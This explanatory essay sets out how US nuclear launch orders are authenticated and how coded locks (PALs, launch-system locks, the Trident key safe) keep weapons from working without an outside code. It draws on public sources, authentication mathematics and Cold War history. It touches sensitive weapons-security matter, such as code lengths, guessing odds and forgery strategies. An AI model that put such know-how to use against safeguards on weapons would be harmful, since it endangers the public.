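# Nuclear Codes That Authenticate an Order and Codes That Unlock a Weapon: Why They Are Held Separately and What That Implies for Autonomous Forces

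## How a US launch order travels from the president to a weapon

The president of the United States carries an authentication code, which lets the receiver of an order check that it came from an authorised sender. The code is on a plastic card about the size of an index card, nicknamed "the biscuit", and it identifies the president to the command centre that will pass on his order. An unlock code, also called an "enable code" in official texts, is a secret that a device must receive before a weapon or launch system can work. In *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 study for the think tank the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle says it is a common misconception that the president carries "the nuclear codes", a secret number that could start a nuclear war. Knight-Boyle adds that a machine at the National Security Agency reportedly generates a new random code for the card every day.

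The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, describes the president's codes only as a means of identifying himself. That fits the rest of the procedure much better than the persistent misconception that he holds launch codes. According to IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?*, a former CIA officer told a podcast in April 2026 that President Trump had tried to use the codes during a White House meeting, but the White House called the story false and nobody has verified it. Air Force staff can also describe the codes imprecisely. *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese's article for a missile wing's public affairs office, paraphrases an officer who handles codes as saying that the agency and US Strategic Command provide the codes for enabling and launching a missile to the president and to the missile crews. Taken literally, that would mean the president has launch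 codes.

The president's authority to order a nuclear strike comes from his office. No other official has it, and he needs nobody's agreement to use it. Weissert (2026) reports in *Trump suggests a standing order to attack Iran if it assassinates him* that if the president dies, the authority passes at once to the vice president, and that the government has no way to arrange an automatic strike in advance. According to Knight-Boyle, however, standing orders from 1957 to 1968 provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack.

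### From the decision to the message

In a surprise missile attack, the case Cold War planners had most in mind, infrared satellites would pick up the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations would pass the data to the warning command NORAD in Colorado, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and US Strategic Command in Nebraska. Officers at the Pentagon centre would turn a presidential decision into a launch message. Strategic Command is responsible for nuclear operations by bombers, missile submarines and land-based intercontinental missiles. Admiral Richard Correll has led it since December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the command.

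Officers at these centres open an emergency conference over secure lines and add progressively more senior officials. If the threat looks real enough, they bring in the president. Once he wants to discuss nuclear options, the call becomes a nuclear decision conference, and the deputy director of operations at the Pentagon centre runs it. The head of Strategic Command would probably brief him on the options. These are in a "black book" inside the "football", a briefcase of some 40 pounds that also holds equipment for sending the order. A military aide carries it near the president at all times. The president may pick a plan from the book, wait, or ask Strategic Command for a new plan, though in a crisis its planners would have time to build one only for a small number of weapons.

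The president's advisers can only advise. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the chain of communication for a launch but not in the chain of command, according to the Congressional Research Service. Any adviser might also be unreachable when the call comes.

After choosing an option, the president identifies himself with the code on his card. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on launch authority adds that the Secretary of Defense might confirm that the order came from the president, but an officer in the Pentagon centre could do this instead. The secretary can therefore at most confirm who gave the order, and cannot veto it.

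Officers at the Pentagon centre next draft the emergency action message, the short coded message that carries a launch order to US nuclear crews. Knight-Boyle puts its length at about 150 characters. The message reportedly contains the strike plan, the time of launch, authentication codes, and the codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. Both kinds of code therefore reach the crew together, which matters for any claim that holding them separately restrains anyone. The evidence is decent but second-hand, since Knight-Boyle relies on a 2017 Bloomberg reconstruction. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear weapons, supports the central point that the crews of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers all need a code from outside, delivered in the message, before they can use their weapons.

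An attack might destroy the Pentagon centre before anyone there could send an order, so the military keeps airborne substitutes, described in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*. The E-4B, a modified Boeing 747, is a flying command centre, and one is always ready to take off within minutes. The E-6B relays orders to submarines, bombers and missile control centres, and its crew can also launch land-based missiles directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear warning, command and communication cites some estimates that the whole apparatus comprises 250 separate systems.

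### In the hands of the launch crew

A launch crew receives the order, checks it and carries it out. For land-based missiles, the crew is two officers in an underground control centre, and the message reaches them within seconds. They take a sealed authenticator from a locked safe. This is a card that matches one at the command that sent the order, and the officers compare its codes with those in the message. If the codes agree, they treat the order as genuine. They enter the strike plan's number into their launch computers, which targets the missiles, and unlock the missiles with codes from the message. The code officer in Wiese's article compares this enabling step, which does not fire the missiles, to cocking a single-action pistol. At the time given in the message, the two officers turn their launch keys together.

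That key turn counts as one vote to launch. Five two-person crews share a squadron of 50 missiles, and a launch requires votes from two crews. Knight-Boyle points out that six launch officers could refuse and the launch would still go ahead, which is true if the six make up three whole crews. But each vote requires both members of a crew, so four refusals in four different crews would leave the squadron one vote short. Even then, an airborne crew could send the launch command by radio, so refusals by underground crews are unlikely to stop a genuine order.

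On a submarine, by contrast, the captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the fire-control key, and a launch reportedly requires four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. On a bomber, the outside code goes to a circuit that must operate before the crew can use its bombs or cruise missiles.

The Pentagon centre could send the message about one minute after the president gives the order. Land-based missiles could fire as little as two minutes after their crews receive it, and submarines would be ready in about 15 minutes. A land-based missile could therefore be in the air about three minutes after the president's order, and nobody can recall or disarm it after launch. The Congressional Research Service took the one-, two- and 15-minute figures from Bruce Blair, an expert on US command and control. Knight-Boyle also cites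 Blair for the two-minute figure, so the two sources do not confirm it independently.

The process is fast because a missile from Russia would arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the US coast in perhaps half that. Analysts estimate that a president who wants to fire before the attack lands would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

The crew can verify that an order is genuine, but they have almost no way to judge whether it is lawful, because nobody tells them why it was given. Knight-Boyle concludes that the only people in a position to question an order are the senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command. They would have more time to do so if the president called them when no attack was under way. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked why the conversation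 was happening. He also said he found it implausible, though theoretically possible, that officers would carry out an illegal order.

### Always and never

The whole arrangement must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use and never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to the Department of Defense. The missile officers in Wiese's article call the first half positive control, the ability to launch on the president's order whatever gets in the way, and the second half nuclear surety, the ability to prevent any launch without that order.

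The two demands conflict, since any check that could stop a wrongful launch could also delay or stop a rightful one. Launch votes are a compromise. A launch takes two crews, so one crew cannot launch on its own. Any two of the five are enough, so one reluctant crew cannot block an authorised launch, and the others can override it if it tries. The programme that screens and monitors nuclear personnel also addresses both demands. Its managers try to exclude people who might launch without an order as well as people who might not turn their keys when ordered.

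Under the two-person rule, at least two cleared and certified people who know the task must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to spot a wrong or unauthorised action. The rule assumes that two insiders are much less likely to go wrong together than one is alone. That seems right for a disturbed or bribed individual, but less so for a group whose members have already agreed on a plan.

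The Department of Defense sets numerical limits on the risk of unintended nuclear detonation. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident, before the enabling signals arrive, the limit is one in a million. The department gives no figure for deliberate misuse in its public chapter. Engineers can test a switch against fire and lightning, but nobody has useful statistics on officers who conspire, so it is hard to see how anyone could calculate one.

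On the "always" side, the military tries to measure the reliability of people as well as hardware. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examines a June 2020 Strategic Command instruction on testing nuclear weapon systems. The instruction defines the reliability of command procedures as the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon. For the radio link between the airborne launch post and the missile sites, it classes 99 per cent connectivity as fully satisfactory and anything below 96 per cent as unacceptable. Hayes objects that planners leave the reliability of command procedures out of their estimate of whether a warhead will reach its target. The overall chance that an order succeeds is therefore unknown, and commanders may be more confident than they should be.

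### What the public can know

The government keeps most of the detail secret, including the president's guidance for nuclear war, the measured performance of the communications, and S-3150.07, its instruction on controlling the use of nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense gives the public little more than a list of the topics in that instruction. The public sources are the department's handbook, briefings for Congress, testimony and interviews from serving and retired officials, documents that researchers obtain under freedom of information law, and reconstructions by outsiders such as Blair. Each has a weakness. Officials decide what to leave out of the handbook. Retired commanders ran the procedures themselves, but some years ago, and they have a stake in the public trusting them. Outsiders borrow from one another, as the timings show.

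Released documents are incomplete too. The Nautilus Institute, which Hayes directs, asked for Strategic Command's papers in October 2018. In its reply, dated November 2020, the command withheld even some unclassified passages, saying that together they would reveal classified relationships. Insiders do not understand everything either. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not once lost his connection to the nuclear force in 27 months, and that he could not really explain why, because the system had developed piecemeal some 50 years before.

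The Strategic Command instruction that Hayes obtained clearly lists checking the order and unlocking the weapon as separate entries. It sets out what has to happen between the sending of a message and the release of a weapon: transmission, receipt, decoding, validation, authentication and verification, and the operation of permissive action links. A permissive action link is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code.

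## Codes that prove an order is genuine

A crew must authenticate an order before it unlocks a weapon. *The Practice of Authentication* (Simmons, 1986) defines authentication as verifying that a message came from its purported sender and that nobody has altered it since. The check must also reject a repeat of a genuine message that the receiver has already accepted. Gustavus Simmons was a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and developed much of the public theory of authentication.

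A message that nobody else can read may still be forged. Simmons gives an example in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*. One person wants to tell another to buy or sell a certain stock, over a telephone line that a third person can hear. Beforehand, the two flip a coin in private. If it lands heads, the caller will say what he means, and if it lands tails, he will say the opposite. An eavesdropper who hears "buy" learns nothing about which order the caller intends, so the secrecy is perfect. But if the eavesdropper can also replace "buy" with "sell", the listener will certainly do the opposite of what the caller wanted, though the eavesdropper will not know whether that means buying or selling.

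A message can also be authenticated without being kept secret. In the early 1970s Sandia was working on seismic stations that would check Russian compliance with a proposed nuclear test ban. The Russians had to be able to read everything the stations sent, to check that the Americans were sending only the agreed data, while the Americans had to know that the Russians had not faked the readings.

Whether the sender is entitled to give the order is a separate question. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, illustrates this in Arms Control Wonk's *Biscuits, Cookies, and Nuclear Bombs* (2010) with the rogue general in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, who has no authority to send his bombers against Russia but is able to do it. A president can also give a genuine, lawful order that is still a terrible idea.

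### The president's card and the crew's card

A US launch order goes through two checks. The president proves who he is to officers at the Pentagon, and the command that sends the order then proves to the launch crew that it sent the message.

According to Burr (2025), a historian of nuclear policy at the National Security Archive, President Kennedy wanted in early 1962 to be able to start a nuclear strike without prior staff work at the Pentagon. He asked what he would have to say to the Joint Chiefs' war room, and how the people there could authenticate his instructions. By November the Pentagon had sent the White House a folder of emergency procedures, which Burr thinks may have contained the answer. It is less clear when presidents began to carry an authentication card, but Burr puts it no later than Jimmy Carter's presidency, which began in 1977.

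Officers in the war room now listen in while the president talks to his advisers, and start preparing a launch order based on what they hear. When he settles on an option, they challenge him to prove his identity, which takes a few seconds, according to Bruce Blair's article for the Arms Control Association, *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's notes on the accuracy of a film about a launch decision put the identity check before the order. The sequence makes little difference to what the code proves. The code is on the card before the president chooses an option, so it cannot depend on his choice, and the officers know which attack he wants only because they heard him say so.

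Presidents have been careless with the card. Carter left his in clothes that went to the dry cleaner, and Ronald Reagan's turned up in a shoe after surgeons operated on him in 1981. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his. Lewis warns that many of these stories come from sensational memoirs, and he points out that procedures exist for replacing a compromised code.

For the crew's card, Lewis quotes Douglas Waller's *Big Red*, a book about life on a Trident missile submarine. A machine at the National Security Agency stamps the same random string of letters and numbers on two plastic cards, then seals each card in metal foil. It does both jobs itself, so nobody ever sees the code. The cards look like wafer bars in tinfoil, hence their nickname, "cookies". One goes aboard the submarine and its twin goes to Strategic Command. Strategic Command opens its card to draft a launch order, and the captain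 opens his to check it. (Waller has Strategic Command drafting the message, whereas Knight-Boyle gives that job to the Pentagon centre. Either way, whoever writes the message needs the twin.)

The sealed foil packet matters as much as the code inside it. Simmons explains that opening the packet leaves visible signs, and that its holder must keep it sealed until it is needed. An intact packet is therefore good evidence that the holder does not know the code and cannot have used it to forge an order. Two people compare the codes by eye, which Lewis thinks makes sense because hackers might get at a code stored in a computer.

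The president's card and the crew's card carry different codes. Lewis explains that if the codes were the same, a local commander could compromise the entire system just by opening his packet, because he could use the code to pass himself off as the president to the Pentagon. There is also a practical reason, which Lewis does not mention: the president's code reportedly changes every day, and nobody can deliver a new foil packet each morning to a submarine hiding in the ocean.

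A crew whose codes match knows that the message came from someone with the twin card. It cannot check the president's own code, so it relies on the officers between them to have challenged him properly and relayed his order accurately.

### What a forger can try

Comparing two cards is about as simple as authentication gets. Mathematicians have since worked out how well any scheme of this general kind can do. In *Codes Which Detect Deception*, Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane (1974) studied a problem that Simmons had brought them about monitoring the production of certain materials for arms control, which they recast as a story about a casino. The manager has been under-reporting the slot machines' takings and pocketing the difference, so the owner fits each machine with a device that prints the day's takings and a tag, a few extra digits computed from the takings and a secret key. The manager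 mails the printed tape to the owner, who has the same key and repeats the computation. The manager knows the true takings, the method and the tag, but not the key. The problem is whether he can report a lower figure with a tag that the owner will accept.

A forger can attack an authentication scheme in two ways. In impersonation, he makes up a message when the real sender has sent nothing. In substitution, he waits for a genuine message and replaces it with another. *Authentication Theory/Coding Theory* (Simmons, 1985) treats this as a game in which the forger can choose either attack, so a scheme is only as secure as its defense against the attack it resists less well.

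Some authentication schemes make it hard to invent a genuine-looking order but easy to alter a real one. In *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, Ross Anderson imagines a commander who can send one of two orders, "Attack Russia" or "Attack China", as a number from 000 to 999. The key has two parts. The first determines which order gets the even numbers and which gets the odd ones. The second is the remainder that every genuine number must leave when the receiver divides it by 337. Suppose Russia is even and the remainder is 12. Then 12 means Russia, and 349, which is 337 more, means China. An enemy who knows the scheme but not the key has a 1 in 337 chance of making up an acceptable number. But an enemy who sees a genuine 12 can always change the order to "Attack China" by adding 337, because the remainder stays the same and the number becomes odd.

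Gilbert and colleagues proved that if there are K equally likely keys, a forger using the best strategy can always succeed with probability at least 1/√K. This is higher than the 1/K chance of guessing the key blindly. Their proof assumed that all messages were equally likely, and Simmons and Ernest Brickell later proved the bound under slightly looser conditions.

A rough argument shows where it comes from. Suppose that each message can have any of t equally likely tags, depending on the key. A forger who picks a tag blindly for his false message is right with probability 1/t, so the designer wants t to be large. But a genuine message with its tag rules out every key that would have given a different tag, and only about K/t keys remain. If the forger picks one of those at random and uses it, he succeeds with probability at least t/K. So a large t helps against the blind guess and hurts against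 the informed one. The designer does best with t = √K, where both chances are 1/√K. (The published proof uses entropy, a measure of the forger's uncertainty, and does not need the tags to be so evenly spread.)

To limit a forger's chance of success to one in a million, the sender and receiver must choose their key from at least a trillion possibilities. Making that chance ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many possible keys.

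### A code small enough to work by hand

Gilbert and colleagues also designed a code that reaches the bound and needs only a simple circuit. A small version of it works like this. Number the possible orders from 0 to 6. The key is a pair of secret numbers, a and b, each also from 0 to 6, which makes 49 possible keys. The tag for order m is

tag = a·m + b (mod 7)

where "mod 7" means that only the remainder after division by 7 counts. If a = 3 and b = 5, order 2 gives 3 × 2 + 5 = 11, which leaves a remainder of 4. The sender transmits the order, 2, and its tag, 4. The receiver does the same sum, also gets 4, and accepts.

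Now suppose that an enemy intercepts this message and wants to replace it with order 3. He can work out that 2a + b leaves a remainder of 4. Seven of the 49 keys fit, one for each value of a, and each gives a tag for order 3:

| a | b | Tag for order 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 |

Every possible tag turns up exactly once. The right one is 0, but to the enemy all seven are equally likely. His chance of success is still 1 in 7, exactly 1/√49, as it was before he saw the genuine message. A faster computer would not help him, because he has already learned everything he can about the key from the message. Cryptographers call this unconditional security. A real system would use a much larger number than 7, but the same argument holds for any prime.

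The key is safe for only one message. If the sender used it again for order 3, with the correct tag of 0, the enemy would have two equations in two unknowns. He could subtract one from the other to get a = 3, then b = 5, and forge any order. The key must also be long. Gilbert and colleagues show that a code that reaches the bound can have at most √K + 1 different messages, so 49 keys allow at most eight, and the key needs roughly twice as many digits as the message. These requirements would be a nuisance for a bank with thousands of long messages a day, but they seem acceptable for an order that a government hopes never to send.

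### Fixed codes and codes that depend on the order

The code on a sealed authenticator is fixed before anyone has an order to send. It protects well against impersonation. Simmons calculates that if the code contains r random bits, an enemy who has to guess it succeeds with probability 1/2^r. Four random letters and digits would bring the chance below one in a million.

A fixed code alone does not protect against substitution. Anyone who could read the message in transit could remove the code and attach it to a different order, and the cards would still match. In the military procedure that Simmons described in the 1980s, the sender therefore encrypted the whole message, including the code, so that an outsider could not find and reuse it. The procedure was secure only while the message stayed completely secret.

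Simmons contrasts this with how the US Federal Reserve authenticated electronic money transfers. The sender's equipment ran the text of the transfer through a cipher in blocks of 64 bits, mixing the result of each block into the next, and used the last result as the tag. The tag therefore depended on the key and every bit of the text. Banks could send the transfer unencrypted. If a thief changed one digit of the amount, the old tag would have one chance in 2^64 of passing, no better than a random guess.

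A matching fixed code proves that the sender had the card, while a matching tag proves that the sender had the key and applied it to this particular order. The difference matters if someone might alter the strike plan between the president and the crew. A fixed code would still match after such a change, so the encryption has to rule it out.

An enemy with enough computing power could try every key, so the bank's tag is not unconditionally secure. Simmons worked through an example with the Data Encryption Standard, the standard cipher at the time, which has 2^56 keys. By the square-root bound, a forger should have been able to achieve about a four-in-a-billion chance of success. In practice the scheme was eight or nine orders of magnitude safer than that because nobody could carry out the search, though purpose-built machines could by the late 1990s. Johansson's *Lecture 15*, from a course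 at Lund University, lists three kinds of protection: unconditionally secure codes, message authentication codes like the bank's, and digital signatures, which become important when the receiver is a machine.

It is not clear that launch orders have ever used one-time tags. Anderson writes that nuclear command and control drove the development of the theory, but the original papers suggest a slightly different history. Gilbert and colleagues credit the monitoring of materials, and Simmons draws his main nuclear example from the seismic stations. Simmons describes the US military authenticating messages with sealed cards that carry a fixed code. The government may well have secretly adopted something better, but the public evidence is for the fixed code. The research has also found wide civilian use. Anderson counts GCM among its offshoots, and GCM is the most common method in modern ciphersuites,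 the sets of algorithms that computers use to protect their connections.

### What a valid code cannot show

All this mathematics deals with threats from outsiders. Simmons assumes that the sender and the receiver trust each other completely, as they must, because they share the same secret and each can produce any message that the other can. He finds this acceptable in the military, where a commander does not worry that a subordinate will invent an order and attribute it to him. The assumption is reasonable when the enemy is a foreign power listening to the radio, but much less so when the people under suspicion are the officers who hold the cards.

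The code also cannot show what state the person reading it is in. A president who is drunk, delusional or held at gunpoint can still give the correct response. Knight-Boyle lists Kennedy's use of strong pain medication, and Richard Nixon's heavy drinking and erratic behaviour before his resignation, among the reasons people worry about leaving the decision to one person. Either man could presumably have read a few characters off a card. The officers on the line might notice something wrong with his voice or reasoning, but the code would still match.

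Lewis notes that, across the whole chain, the codes show that someone has authorised the use of nuclear weapons, but people still have to judge whether to believe it and act. As the Cold War ended, a government advisory committee led by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick reviewed these arrangements and considered loyal and capable personnel the most important layer of protection.

US service members must carry out all legal launch orders, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, but an authentication code has no bearing on whether an order is legal. The council adds that reform proposals now concentrate on preventing an unwise first strike rather than an unauthorised launch. Better authentication would not prevent an unwise strike, because a president who ordered one would still pass the identity check.

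## Codes that make a weapon able to work

An authentication code gives a person a reason to act, whereas an unlock code changes what a machine can do. A secret is an unlock code if the weapon or launcher would not respond without it, even if a willing crew followed every other step. If the equipment would still work and only the crew's training would keep them from using it, the secret is not an unlock code.

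The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Glossary of Nuclear Weapons Materiel and Related Terms*, an official dictionary made public in 2022, describes how a code works on the switch that guards an aircraft's weapons. Inserting the code enables the switch, which allows the crew to prearm a weapon. A prearmed weapon will begin the sequence that ends in a nuclear explosion once somebody arms, launches or releases it. So after the code enables the switch, people must still prearm the weapon and then arm, launch or release it before it can explode.

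Official names do not reliably show whether a code authenticates an order or unlocks a weapon. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) uses the term "Authorize" for entering the code of a permissive action link (PAL). The Department of Defense's current public handbook says that bomber crews need an "authorization code" from outside. Both are unlock codes, because the PAL code opens a lock and the bomber's code operates a circuit, even though both terms sound like proof that someone in charge has given an order.

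Some signals that a weapon needs are not secret. Modern US weapons contain switches called stronglinks, which block the electrical path to the detonators until they receive a particular pattern of long and short pulses. Any other pattern makes them lock up. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, points out that the right pattern is unclassified. Engineers chose it to prevent accidents, not to stop unauthorized people, because lightning or a fire is extremely unlikely to produce it. Some weapons also have a secret code that makes them unable to work, by letting their guardians disable vital parts without an explosion.

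### Where the locks sit

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, describes coded locks in the warhead, in the systems that serve bombs and cruise missiles, and in the launch system for land-based missiles. It also describes a simpler arrangement, in which the military removes a vital part and stores it securely elsewhere until a launch order arrives.

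The PAL, the lock in the warhead, blocks the circuits that prearm the weapon. Because it travels with the weapon, it still protects a bomb stolen from its bunker or taken off its aircraft.

For bombs and cruise missiles, the manual describes a Code Enable System, which also controls the prearming circuits. On an aircraft, a crew member enters the code on a controller in the crew compartment. The controller sends it to a second unit, which compares it with the codes in its memory. If the code matches, a third unit closes the prearming circuits, which it otherwise keeps open. Because this lock is part of the aircraft, it controls what the crew can do in flight but does not protect a bomb in storage.

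Land-based missiles have a Positive Enable System, which prevents a crew from launching them without a code. This lock is in the launch system rather than in the warhead, so a thief who removed the warhead would leave the lock behind.

The simplest lock is a safe that holds a necessary part of the weapon. The weapon itself does not check a code, but it cannot work without the part, so the safe's combination has the same effect as an electronic unlock code.

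These classes overlap in official language. The glossary defines a PAL as a device that prevents "arming and/or launching" until someone inserts a code, and allows some of its equipment to be outside the weapon. This definition is broad enough to include a lock on a launch system, which may be why people often call every coded nuclear lock a PAL. The distinction still matters because a PAL mainly protects against someone who gets hold of the weapon, while a launch-system lock mainly protects against the crew who operate the system.

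The current handbook drops the names from 1996. It groups land-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers under "system coded control" and treats PALs separately. It also says that not every weapon has every kind of protection, so a given American nuclear weapon may lack some of these locks, and those it has may not all be closed at once.

### Weapons on allied airfields

PALs began as a way to control American weapons in Europe. By the end of the 1950s the United States had stationed many nuclear weapons there for its NATO allies to use in a war. Around 1960 an inspection team found allied aircraft waiting on runways with live nuclear weapons aboard and foreign pilots in the cockpits. At one German airfield, the only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew,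 a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

President Kennedy wondered whether such arrangements were even legal, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending the allies more weapons until there were plans to put PALs on them. Officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon, or that a mentally ill person might try to fire one.

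Kennedy's decision survives in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). It consists of his memorandum of 6 June and an earlier one from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four possible aims for the locks, in order of difficulty:

1. to stop a single psychotic individual
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control
3. to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle
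4. to make sure that a weapon would be useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it by force

Wiesner thought that existing safeguards met the first aim, at least in part, and that the proposed locks would probably meet it in full. He also expected the locks to deter unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons. But he said that fully achieving the fourth aim would require further work on weapons that destroy themselves if someone tries to bypass the lock. The first PALs were therefore never meant to fully protect a weapon from an organised group that had captured it and had time to work on it.

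He estimated the cost of five programmes. The smallest, at $2.9 million, covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied aircraft kept at high alert. The largest, at $23.4 million, covered every weapon sent to NATO, including those for American forces and for carrier aircraft in European waters. Kennedy chose the largest. Fear of the allies was the original motive, but it cannot have been the only one, because Kennedy also put locks on American forces' weapons.

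The equipment was basic. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take this lock would temporarily have a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, a part the weapon needed to work. The plugs for these bombs, and for artillery shells and short-range missiles, would be kept in safes that could destroy their contents. The Davy Crockett, a weapon small enough for troops to carry close to the front, would get none of this equipment because Wiesner's programme had no suitable hardware for it.

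Wiesner stressed that any level of command could hold the numbers. If necessary, the American officer guarding the weapon could have the number, and the weapon would then be as ready as it had been without a lock. A PAL thus restrains only people who do not have its code. Wiesner also thought that headquarters could send the number wherever it could send a "go code", the order to attack. The modern practice of sending both codes in one message is close to what he had in mind in 1962.

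Many officers opposed the locks because they resented the suggestion that the military could not be trusted and feared that a lock might fail in wartime. Wiesner had argued that such simple equipment would not make the weapons less reliable, though he accepted that a weapon would be useless if its code never arrived. Bellovin says the generals came to accept the locks because they could then put weapons near the front with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

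Installation was slow. During the Cuban missile crisis, four months after Kennedy's memorandum, the Jupiters in Turkey still had no PALs, and the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's permission. Some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL in 1974. In 1981 about half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks.

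Missiles based in the United States raised a separate question because no ally could seize them. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locks for the main land-based missile until officials had studied a feasibility report. Bombers and land-based missiles had coded launch controls by about 1977, and by then officials had begun to worry about American insiders as well as allies. Bruce Blair said that the unlock code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros until 1977, which the Air Force has disputed. If he was right, the locks provided no control because everyone knew the code.

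### From one code to six

The first electromechanical PALs, Category A, accepted a single four-digit code and were fitted to missile warheads, including the Pershing's. Category B also used one four-digit code, but a crew could enter it from the cockpit, which suited bombs. Sandia's engineers originally designed Category D for the short-range Lance missile. It could hold six different six-digit codes, any of which would let the crew arm the weapon.

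Holding six codes in one lock lets a commander unlock some weapons without unlocking the rest. Suppose he has three weapons. Technicians put code P into the first weapon only, code Q into the first and second, and code R into all three. The commander can then unlock one, two or three weapons by sending a single code. If each lock held only one code, he would have to either give every weapon the same code, which would unlock them all together, or give each its own, which would mean sending a long list of codes to unlock many weapons.

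In this example, P and Q are selective unlock codes, which unlock only chosen weapons, and R is a universal unlock code, which unlocks them all. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) applies these terms to missiles on land and on submarines. If the president orders a limited strike, a selective code lets crews fire specific missiles at specific targets. The crews have the keys to fire other missiles, but not the codes to unlock them. The universal code would let them fire all their missiles.

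The extra codes make a lucky guess more likely. One random guess at the old lock's four-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. With six digits there are a million possible codes, so if the new lock accepted only one, the chance would be 1 in a million, or 100 times lower. Because it accepts six, the chance is about 1 in 167,000, which is only about 17 times lower than with the old lock.

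The next table also shows what would happen if a lock shut down after three wrong codes, a limit chosen only for illustration. The last column gives the average number of tries someone would need to find the code if there were no limit and no guess were repeated.

| Lock | One guess | Three guesses | Average tries with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four digits, one valid code | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | about 5,000 |
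| Six digits, one valid code | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | about 500,000 |
| Six digits, six valid codes | 6 in 1,000,000 | 18 in 1,000,000 | about 143,000 |

If a lock allows unlimited guesses, a patient guesser will eventually open it, and extra digits only make that take longer. A limit of three guesses would leave him a 3 in 10,000 chance of opening even a four-digit lock. Bellovin says that a modern weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong codes, and that recent codes have six or 12 digits. A 12-digit code has a trillion possible values, so a lock could accept hundreds of them as correct and still be almost impossible to guess.

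These odds apply only to someone who has reached the lock, which for a PAL normally means getting past fences, guards and the two-person rule. Someone forging a launch order, however, might try it by radio from another continent.

A code that is hard to guess would be of little use if someone could bypass the lock, so engineers also build PALs to resist bypass. A weapons designer quoted by Bellovin, a computer security researcher, said that bypassing one should be about as hard as taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. The 1996 manual says only that coded locks "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts. People outside the government cannot easily check which description is more accurate. Bellovin searched the public record at length and concluded that he still knew nothing definite about how PALs work.

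### Warheads that are already unlocked

The permissive action link (PAL) on a missile warhead probably protects it only in storage and transit, not once the missile is on alert. According to Blair and colleagues, technicians unlock the PALs on the warheads of land-based and submarine missiles before fitting the warheads to the part of the missile that carries them. The unlock code in a launch message must therefore be for the launch system rather than the warhead.

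This does not quite fit Knight-Boyle's account, in which the message reportedly carries codes for both the missiles and the warheads. Blair and colleagues' account is more specific and makes practical sense, since a crew in an underground control centre does not need to operate a separate lock on every warhead. The Department of the Air Force's software manual also provides for early unlocking. Entering a PAL code before a nuclear mission starts does not count towards one of the manual's requirements for showing human intent. Similarly, when B-1 bombers stood on nuclear alert, the PALs in their weapons were open before take-off, and the crew depended on a code from outside to release the weapons.

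When a lock is already open, its code is still an unlock code by design, but it no longer restrains anyone. An assessment of what a crew cannot do without outside help should therefore count only the locks that are closed at the time. For a missile on alert, the only closed lock is apparently the one on the launch system.

### The safe on a Trident submarine

For most of the Cold War, American missile submarines had no lock that needed a code from outside the submarine. The Navy did without one because a submarine was unlikely to be captured at sea, no foreign troops had custody of its weapons, and a message might not reach a crew deep underwater. It relied instead on a launch procedure that needed several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew. In 1992 the advisory committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick recommended a control that required a message from outside, and the Navy had it fully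 in place by 1 October 1997.

The main control is the safe that holds the fire-control key. Reportedly, nobody on board knows the combination. Strategic Command keeps the combination, and the crew receives it with the launch order.

This combination is as much an unlock code as the number for a PAL, even though no missile ever receives it. It opens the safe that holds the key, and the launch system needs that key to work. Without the combination, a captain and crew who all wanted to launch would still lack the key. Wiesner's 1962 plan put arming plugs in safes for much the same reason.

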